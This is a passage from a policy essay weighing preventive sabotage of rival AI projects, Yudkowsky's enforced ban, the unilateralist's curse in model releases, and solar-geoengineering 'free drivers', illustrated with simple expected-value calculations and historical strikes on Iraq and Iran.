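But a government's decision to strike depends on what it believes, and Chinese policymakers mostly think that stage is far off. Mazarr sees no sign that either government expects a sudden and decisive defeat. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case it would want to spy on American projects rather than sabotage them.

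Mueller advises a state leading in AI not to exaggerate what the technology will do for its military power, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away goes against this advice, because a Chinese official who believed it would draw the same conclusion about an American lead.

### Whether anyone could see the danger in time

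AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear missile launch is a single event that early-warning systems can usually detect. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. It might also hide its data centres or spread training across many sites. Even if a rival could see all the hardware, it might misjudge what the models could do. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

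In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary from March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr wrote that this uncertainty could itself be dangerous. They imagined each country watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" (quoted by Mazarr). Each would be afraid of striking too late, so a false alarm could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line, the point at which a rival should expect sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt superintelligence development, objected that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put that step at months to years, and that countries could agree on an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster.

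They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no country has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. A country that misjudged the line would learn of its mistake from an early and limited act of sabotage.

Vagueness works for the power grid partly because everyone would notice a blackout. Automated research is much harder to recognize. Even METR's estimate didn't settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed a similar threshold in the company's own safety policy. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment from stolen documents and satellite images, then decide whether to risk a war over it.

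### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case that AI projects are vulnerable. The best chips come from a fragile supply chain, security at most AI companies is lax, and large data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground. A country could protect its projects, but doing so would take years and slow its own progress.

Critics reply that an attack could damage a rival's AI project without stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that cyberattacks alone may not be enough. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both sides may be right about the different aims they have in mind, since delaying a training run for six months is much easier than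 keeping a superpower from ever building superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to MAIM, worry that if AI companies became very hard to infiltrate or disrupt, only the threat of missiles would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore want countries to avoid securing their projects too heavily, but poor security also helps criminals and smaller states steal dangerous models.

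Attacks on the chip supply chain have their own dangers. Export controls have cut China off from many of the advanced chips made in Taiwan. NonZero Newsletter argues that China used to have a reason to keep the factories there intact, but that under the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it might want to disable them if the United States came close to AGI.

### Whether the threat would hold anyone back

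Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well keep going and hope to escape sabotage.

A threat to attack a country's AI project works best when it comes with an attractive offer for stopping. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the country and a successful attack would leave it with 0. If stopping would also leave it with 0, the country should continue however small its chance of escaping attack. If it could instead develop AI slowly alongside its rival, and this was worth 40, it should continue only if its chance of escaping was above 40%. If the attack would also cost it 50 in other damage, that threshold rises to 60%. Much of MAIM's value would therefore depend on what the two countries could negotiate.

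Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. They say that even if one did, the threat would still be useful because it could push the country towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. A government that refused all talks while fortifying its data centres would also reveal its intentions.

The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might still risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, especially if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

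Retaliation in kind might not be much of a deterrent. Mueller, Rehman and Mazarr point out that a country losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to destroy the leader's. Mueller also thinks attacks below some level must carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure in advance what that level is.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a country no matter who is behind it. That is true, but it conflicts with their idea that early attacks can serve as warnings. A country that suffers an unexplained failure doesn't learn whom it has alarmed or what it should stop doing. If the attacker identifies itself, the warning is clear, but retaliation becomes more likely.

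The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the phrase better describes the pursuit of superintelligence, and that such a bid for dominance could itself count as an act of war. Most governments today would regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms might shift that far, but a government that attacked before then would look like the aggressor.

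Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put odds on the main steps, with the United States in the lead:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| China attacks American projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

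Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney's estimates are personal judgments, but they show how a theory can be plausible at every step and still probably fail. The second and third steps affect each other. If China expected the United States to retaliate, the 60% estimate for an attack might fall to 30%, and the total to about 13%.

The main danger is that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Delaney's figures imply a 17% chance of this (70% × 60% × 40%), though that includes everything from further sabotage to nuclear war. Other analysts think any attack is less likely. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, examines three scenarios and finds a low probability of war in all of them. It also finds that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting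 one. MAIM is mostly about attacks by the country that is behind, so it may overlook the country more likely to attack.

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and spread out and protect their infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) also recommends resilience, so that the United States could survive whatever happened on the way to AGI. Resilience is close to the reverse of MAIM, under which projects should stay vulnerable. It would probably make war less likely, but it does little about loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI development.

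### Yudkowsky's case for enforcing a ban by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a different argument for force two years before MAIM. In a March 2023 essay for Time, he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the largest computing clusters, track the sale of AI chips, and lower the limit on training as methods improved.

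Yudkowsky's essay became notorious for its views on enforcement. He wrote that members of the agreement should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a forbidden cluster that a country outside it was building. He also wrote that members should fear a violation of the ban more than a war between nations, and that those with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

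Yudkowsky proposed conventional attacks on data centres and accepted that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, but he didn't propose using nuclear weapons first. He later clarified that he meant predictable action by states, not violence by individuals. The ban would also bind the countries enforcing it, so he wasn't recommending that one country bomb another to win the race. A country practising MAIM, by contrast, could sabotage its rival and continue its own research.

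He argues that a ban with one holdout would fail, because a single superintelligence could kill everyone. If its members backed down whenever a nuclear power objected, any nuclear power could ignore the ban, so he thinks they must be willing to risk nuclear war. If everyone believed they were willing, they would seldom have to act.

A ban of this kind would solve one of MAIM's problems, the lack of a clear red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by Abecassis, finds that MAIM falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. A treaty could draw the line at a stated amount of computing power, so countries would know in advance what was forbidden.

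But it would not make the threat credible. The countries most likely to refuse to join are those best able to build superintelligence, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. If either refused, its leaders would probably doubt that other countries would risk nuclear retaliation against their own cities by attacking a data centre. A treaty that both had joined would need force mainly against weaker countries, and sanctions and control of the chip supply might be enough to make those countries comply.

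Others reject Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone should accept a large risk of nuclear war to stop it. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance at a median of 5%, which makes the decision much closer. Delaney says reasonable people can disagree about the decision, depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be and whether they think researchers can make AI safe without a long pause.

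### When a strike removes more risk than it adds

Both arguments depend on the same comparison. A strike makes sense only if:

reduction in AI risk × loss from an AI catastrophe > increase in war risk × loss from war

The reduction in AI risk has three parts, so the condition becomes:

p × s × (1 − r) × A > (w₁ − w₀) × W

Here p is the chance that the rival's project would cause a catastrophe if left alone, and s is the chance that the strike disables it. r is the chance that the catastrophe happens even after a successful strike, because the rival rebuilds or someone else makes the same mistake. The risk of war is w₁ with the strike and w₀ without it. A is the loss from the AI catastrophe, and W is the loss from the war.

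Suppose the AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion. The project has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the strike has a 50% chance of working, and the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening anyway. The strike raises the risk of war from 5% to 15%. These numbers are invented, and each later row of the table changes only one of them.

| Assumption | Expected deaths avoided | Expected deaths added | Does the strike pass? |
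|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 200 million | 100 million | Yes |
| The project's risk is 3% | 60 million | 100 million | No |
| The strike has a 20% chance of working | 80 million | 100 million | No |
| The catastrophe has an 80% chance of happening anyway | 80 million | 100 million | No |
| The strike raises the risk of war to 30% | 200 million | 250 million | No |
| A nuclear war would kill 3 billion people | 200 million | 300 million | No |
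| The risk of war is already 12% without a strike | 200 million | 30 million | Yes |
| The project's risk is 95% | 1.9 billion | 100 million | Yes |

Five of these changes are enough to reverse the answer, and experts' disagreements about most of the numbers are larger than these changes. For example, superforecasters and AI researchers differ more than tenfold in their estimates of extinction risk.

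The last two rows show where supporters of force differ from their critics. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race to superintelligence would bring a high risk of war anyway, so sabotage would add little to that risk. Yudkowsky thinks the project's risk is close to 100%, and even at 95% the strike would pass if it made nuclear war certain.

Giving weight to future generations increases the estimated loss from extinction. If that loss were ten times as large, the strike would pass in every row. But a nuclear war could also permanently damage civilization, so a calculation that counts future generations only in the loss from extinction is biased towards attacking.

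Covert sabotage is easier to justify on expected deaths than a missile strike. If sabotage had only a 10% chance of stopping the project but raised the risk of war by just one percentage point, it would avoid 40 million expected deaths and add 10 million. When estimating the risk of war, planners would have to include the chance that the rival responds and the two countries escalate, which is easy to overlook when each step looks small.

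A government may also weigh the losses differently from everyone else. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of being defeated because of the rival's project, and considers defeat as bad as nuclear war. With the other starting values, a strike lowers the risk of defeat by 12.5 percentage points and raises the risk of nuclear war by 10 points, so the government attacks. People in other countries would share the danger of the war and might gain nothing.

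A strike can pass the test and still be worse than a less dangerous alternative. In the first row, the strike saves a net 100 million expected lives, but a negotiated slowdown that reduced the AI risk by two percentage points without adding any risk of war would save 160 million.

### What earlier preventive attacks achieved

In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This became known as the one percent doctrine.

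Treating a 1% chance as a certainty can be sensible when the response does little harm. A 1% chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb is a good reason to question the scientists and secure the material. But it is a bad way to decide whether to start a war. If the project's risk in the example above were 1%, the strike would avoid 20 million expected deaths and fail the test. Treating the 1% as a certainty raises the figure to 2 billion. The doctrine doesn't treat the risks of attacking as certainties, although a 1% chance that a war goes disastrously wrong deserves the same treatment.

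Critics see this reasoning in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Supporters of the war had some grounds for suspicion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had found a much larger nuclear programme than Western intelligence had realized. But American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American troops. In terms of the inequality, its planners greatly overestimated p and underestimated the harm the war would do.

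Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was much smaller. Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Supporters say the raid denied Iraq a source of plutonium for a bomb. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid for making that war easier.

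The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that the attack backfired. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which the 1991 war interrupted. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike achieved its immediate aim and still raised the risk. The inequality allows for this only if r can exceed 1. An attack on an AI project could similarly lead its developers to continue in secret, with fewer outside evaluators and more reason to hurry.

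Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Supporters could point out that the sites were heavily damaged and that the regional war many people feared did not follow that summer. Iran retaliated against American forces with a missile attack on a base in Qatar that killed nobody.

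President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites, but an early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed the program by only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Critics add that Iran restricted international inspections, and that inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. That war may have had other aims too, but the two governments evidently did not think the first strikes had solved the problem. Prevention may require repeated attacks, each with a new risk of escalation.

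These cases probably make attacks on AI projects look safer than they would be. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. Bombing a reactor destroys it, but developers can keep copies of a model in several places.

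Governments have also considered preventive attacks and decided against them. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities because they feared what Mao Zedong would do with a bomb. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. China has never used one in war, but that doesn't prove the fear was foolish, since a small risk usually passes without a disaster. An attack would have started a conflict and caused only a delay of unknown length.

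## When one party acts alone on its own judgment

A government can launch a preventive strike even if it alone thinks the strike is justified. If several governments could carry one out, the government most likely to attack is the one that most overestimates the benefit, even if all the others have rightly decided against attacking. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). It affects even parties who want what is best for everyone, and it applies to publishing a dangerous AI model as well as to attacking the people building one.

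### How the curse works

Suppose several laboratories have each built the same model, and any of them could publish its weights. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has to judge this for itself. Let q be the chance that a laboratory wrongly thinks publication would be beneficial, and n the number of laboratories. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − q)ⁿ. So:

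chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% with five laboratories and 88% with twenty. The chance rises even though the laboratories in the larger group are no worse at judging, because the most optimistic one can publish without the others' agreement.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. But a bidder who overpays loses their own money, whereas a laboratory that publishes a dangerous model also harms other people.

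Bostrom and colleagues derive q from the size of the parties' errors. If an act has a true value of −1 and the parties' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, each party has about a 16% chance of thinking the act is good. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the act were three times as harmful and the errors were the same size, that chance would be about 0.5%. The curse is therefore strongest when errors are large compared with the harm. This is worrying for AI, where well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold.

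One of their historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. Other scientists could have made the same discovery, and some may have kept quiet about it too. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which by their account set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

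The formula probably overstates the problem for AI companies in one way. They hire from the same pool of researchers and run similar tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If five companies always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10% instead of 41%. But companies also profit from releasing models and, as Tan's saviour premium suggests, may trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. Both would raise q, each company's chance of a wrongful release.

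### Power to act and power to veto

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite bias, against acting. The table shows the results of four decision rules if each of five parties has an independent 10% chance of misjudging any act, whether harmful or beneficial.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party can act | 41% | 0.001% |
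| One chosen party decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one party can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues use the UN Security Council as an example of the last rule, because any of its five permanent members can block a resolution. Many vetoes protect national interests, but some may reflect honest disagreement about what is best for everyone. The United States, for instance, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would obstruct peace talks.

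A veto makes sense when a harmful act would do enough damage. If harmful and beneficial proposals were equally common in this example, a veto would be better than a majority vote only if a harmful act did at least 47 times as much damage as a beneficial act did good. Building a superintelligence that might kill everyone could easily meet that condition, but releasing a slightly better coding assistant probably wouldn't.

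No one can veto frontier AI development worldwide, so any developer can go ahead or ruin a joint pause by breaking it. An overly optimistic company can therefore expose everyone to the consequences of its mistake, while an overly pessimistic company that pauses alone stops only its own work. This biases the world towards going too fast. A law that let any one of five evaluators block a release would create the opposite bias, and with these numbers it would block 41% of safe models.

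### Remedies

The parties can start by pooling their evidence and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues see two limits to this: people often still disagree after hearing everything the others know, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous in itself. For example, a laboratory deciding whether to publish a recipe for a biological weapon can't safely circulate the recipe to get other people's opinions.

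A party can also act as if its choice were decisive. If any one party can go ahead, its decision to do so matters only when all the others have decided against it. The party should therefore judge the act as if everyone else had examined it and said no. Suppose the true values of possible acts average zero and vary as much as the errors in judging them. On the scale used above, each of two parties should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. This works without communication, but a party needs to know roughly how many others could act. An AI company must also guess whether its rivals held back a similar model because they thought it was dangerous or because it was too expensive to run.

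The remaining remedy is for each party to act as the group decides, even if it still disagrees. The parties could obey an existing law, hold a majority vote, or each imagine how a vote would go and follow that result. American microbiologists did something like this in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

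Obeying national law helps less with AI, because the most permissive country then sets the standard for the rest. Voting raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a technology is too dangerous may never develop the ability to use it, so a vote among those who can use it leaves out many sceptics. A vote among frontier AI developers would have this bias, and it would also exclude the middle powers and almost everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

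### When conformity silences a justified warning

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to it presumably thought leaking it would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle throughout history might not have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, treats this concession as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a wider electorate might have approved of Ellsberg's leak. Past societies may also have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it. In that case,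 the curse would be a larger problem wherever the pressure to conform has weakened.

AI companies have both problems. Suppose 100 employees know about a secret project, and exposing it would be a mistake. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to expose it, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Now suppose exposing it would be right, but each employee has only a 1% chance of speaking up because they fear for their careers. There is then a 37% chance that everybody stays silent, and a general rule of deferring to colleagues would make silence even more likely.

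An employee's choice of what to reveal matters as much as the decision to reveal anything. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism to protest nuclear secrecy. They accepted that this might help other countries build one. An employee of an AI company can often avoid that trade-off by reporting that a model failed a safety test without publishing its weights or explaining how to misuse it. The company can answer a mistaken report, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

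### Whether withholding a model achieves anything

A laboratory may argue that holding back a dangerous model is pointless because somebody else will release one anyway. But if four other laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of releasing one, there is a 66% chance that none will. Each laboratory that accepts the argument also becomes another one willing to release, which makes a release more likely.

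But withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an example in which sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, by stealing a model or building their own, while defenders take 1.43 years. After two years, 15% of these attackers and 25% of the defenders would still be without one, so publishing the model at that point would help a larger share of the defenders.

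Publishing isn't necessarily the better choice, because amateur attackers would rarely find a substitute and so would gain almost the full benefit of a release. Commey compares four policies, ranging from access only through the developer to publishing the weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

### The free driver in solar geoengineering

The unilateralist's curse comes from mistakes, but one party can also impose a bad outcome on others without making a mistake. Solar geoengineering is the standard example. Particles in the upper atmosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had this effect, lowering average temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites an estimate that offsetting this century's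 expected warming would cost about $8 billion a year. A determined country with a medium-sized economy could fund and carry out such a program alone if nobody stopped it.

Countries would want different amounts of cooling. Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees. If each can add particles and none can remove them, the world gets 1.5 degrees, which is more than four of the five want. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the "free driver", in contrast to a free rider, who leaves others to pay for something everyone wants.

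Weitzman's solution is a vote that makes cooling harder to increase than to reduce. The share of votes needed for an increase is:

harm from too much cooling ÷ (harm from too much + harm from too little)

If each degree of excess cooling does three times as much harm as each degree of insufficient cooling, an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a reduction needs one-quarter. In the example, the countries would settle on 0.2 degrees. Weitzman admits that the proposal is naive, since there are few precedents for binding international votes. If votes depended on population, as he suggests, China and India could together block any increase. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would have little reason to accept such a vote on AI.

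Weitzman's case resembles some AI decisions more than others. Most countries can't afford to build a frontier model, so few can set the pace of development. Publishing a finished model's weights is much closer to his case, because it costs almost nothing and can't be undone. Pooling estimates won't stop a free driver, who may understand the consequences and still prefer them.

The outcome changes when others can reverse the act. LSE, a London university, describes a game in which countries can cool the planet or warm it to cancel out another country's cooling. The game ends with either an arms race or no country intervening, depending on how closely the countries agree on the best temperature. Sabotage of AI projects could have similarly unstable results.

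### What governments and start-ups have done

By October 2026 nobody had carried out solar geoengineering on a scale that could cool the planet, according to *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026). The American start-up Make Sunsets had launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits", but by spring 2025 it had reported releasing only about 0.1 tonnes of the gas. It had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

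Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is better funded. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and hopes to sell the technology to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Co-founder Yanai Yedvab argues that governments may need the technology within a decade and that it would be irresponsible not to have it ready. Some AI developers make a similar argument for having safe systems ready before less careful rivals have theirs.

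Governments have mostly funded research on solar geoengineering or called for restraint. Britain has committed £56.8 million to a programme that allows small outdoor experiments. In April 2026 the EU called for a moratorium on deployment, and it later offered €35 million for work on detecting interventions and tracing who was responsible. CFG's *From moratorium to mandate* supports the EU's position and argues that Europe has already learned from AI what happens when rules lag behind private investment. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) finds no comprehensive legal framework, although countries agreed under the UN biodiversity convention to a de facto moratorium on outdoor activities.

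No free driver has appeared so far, despite the low price of geoengineering. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports a Harvard finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. This is only weak reassurance about the future, because Weitzman's free driver was a country desperate to escape severe climate damage. It is weaker still for AI, because developers can earn money from every advance.

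Opponents have been better at stopping small experiments. Harvard cancelled its SCoPEx project in March 2024 after years of argument over outdoor tests. Indigenous Saami people had opposed an earlier plan to run it in Sweden. That same year, a test that sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in California ended quickly after local protests, as Marcus describes in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. Residents had good reason to want a say, but if many groups can block a small test while no institution can reliably block full deployment, the world may learn too little before somebody acts.

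### When acting alone makes sense

The case for acting alone is strongest when the step requires little sacrifice, is reversible, and produces a result others can learn from. A short pause by one AI company can meet all these conditions. If the company was too pessimistic, it loses a few weeks, with no loss to its rivals.

One company's pause may not reduce the risk much alone, so its value depends partly on how others respond. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of value from a month's delay but would gain 20 if the whole industry delayed. Pausing first is worthwhile if it raises the others' chance of following by more than five percentage points. Anthropic took a step of this kind, with little sacrifice, when it decided to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

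*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those that need others' consent, and unconditional commitments from conditional ones. An unconditional commitment made alone is the easiest to arrange, and often involves a step that is hard to reverse. Being hard to reverse makes the commitment believable, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct. A company unsure of the danger could instead pause for a month and promise to extend the pause only if its rivals pause too.

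Giving defenders early access to a model is another limited step. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a laboratory's choice between releasing a model to everyone at once and releasing it to defenders first. Releasing to defenders first was the better choice in 80–95% of simulations, and in 95% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had the largest jump in offensive ability in the study. The simulations assume that attackers stay one generation behind while defenders have early access, which favours releasing to defenders first.

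Commey's assumptions are less favourable because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. If defenders take six months on average to put protections in place, a six-month head start gives a typical defender about a 52% chance of finishing before attackers get the model or a substitute. Even an unlimited delay would raise this only to 68%. Faster defenders would help more than a longer wait. If they took three months on average, the six-month head start would give them about a 74% chance.
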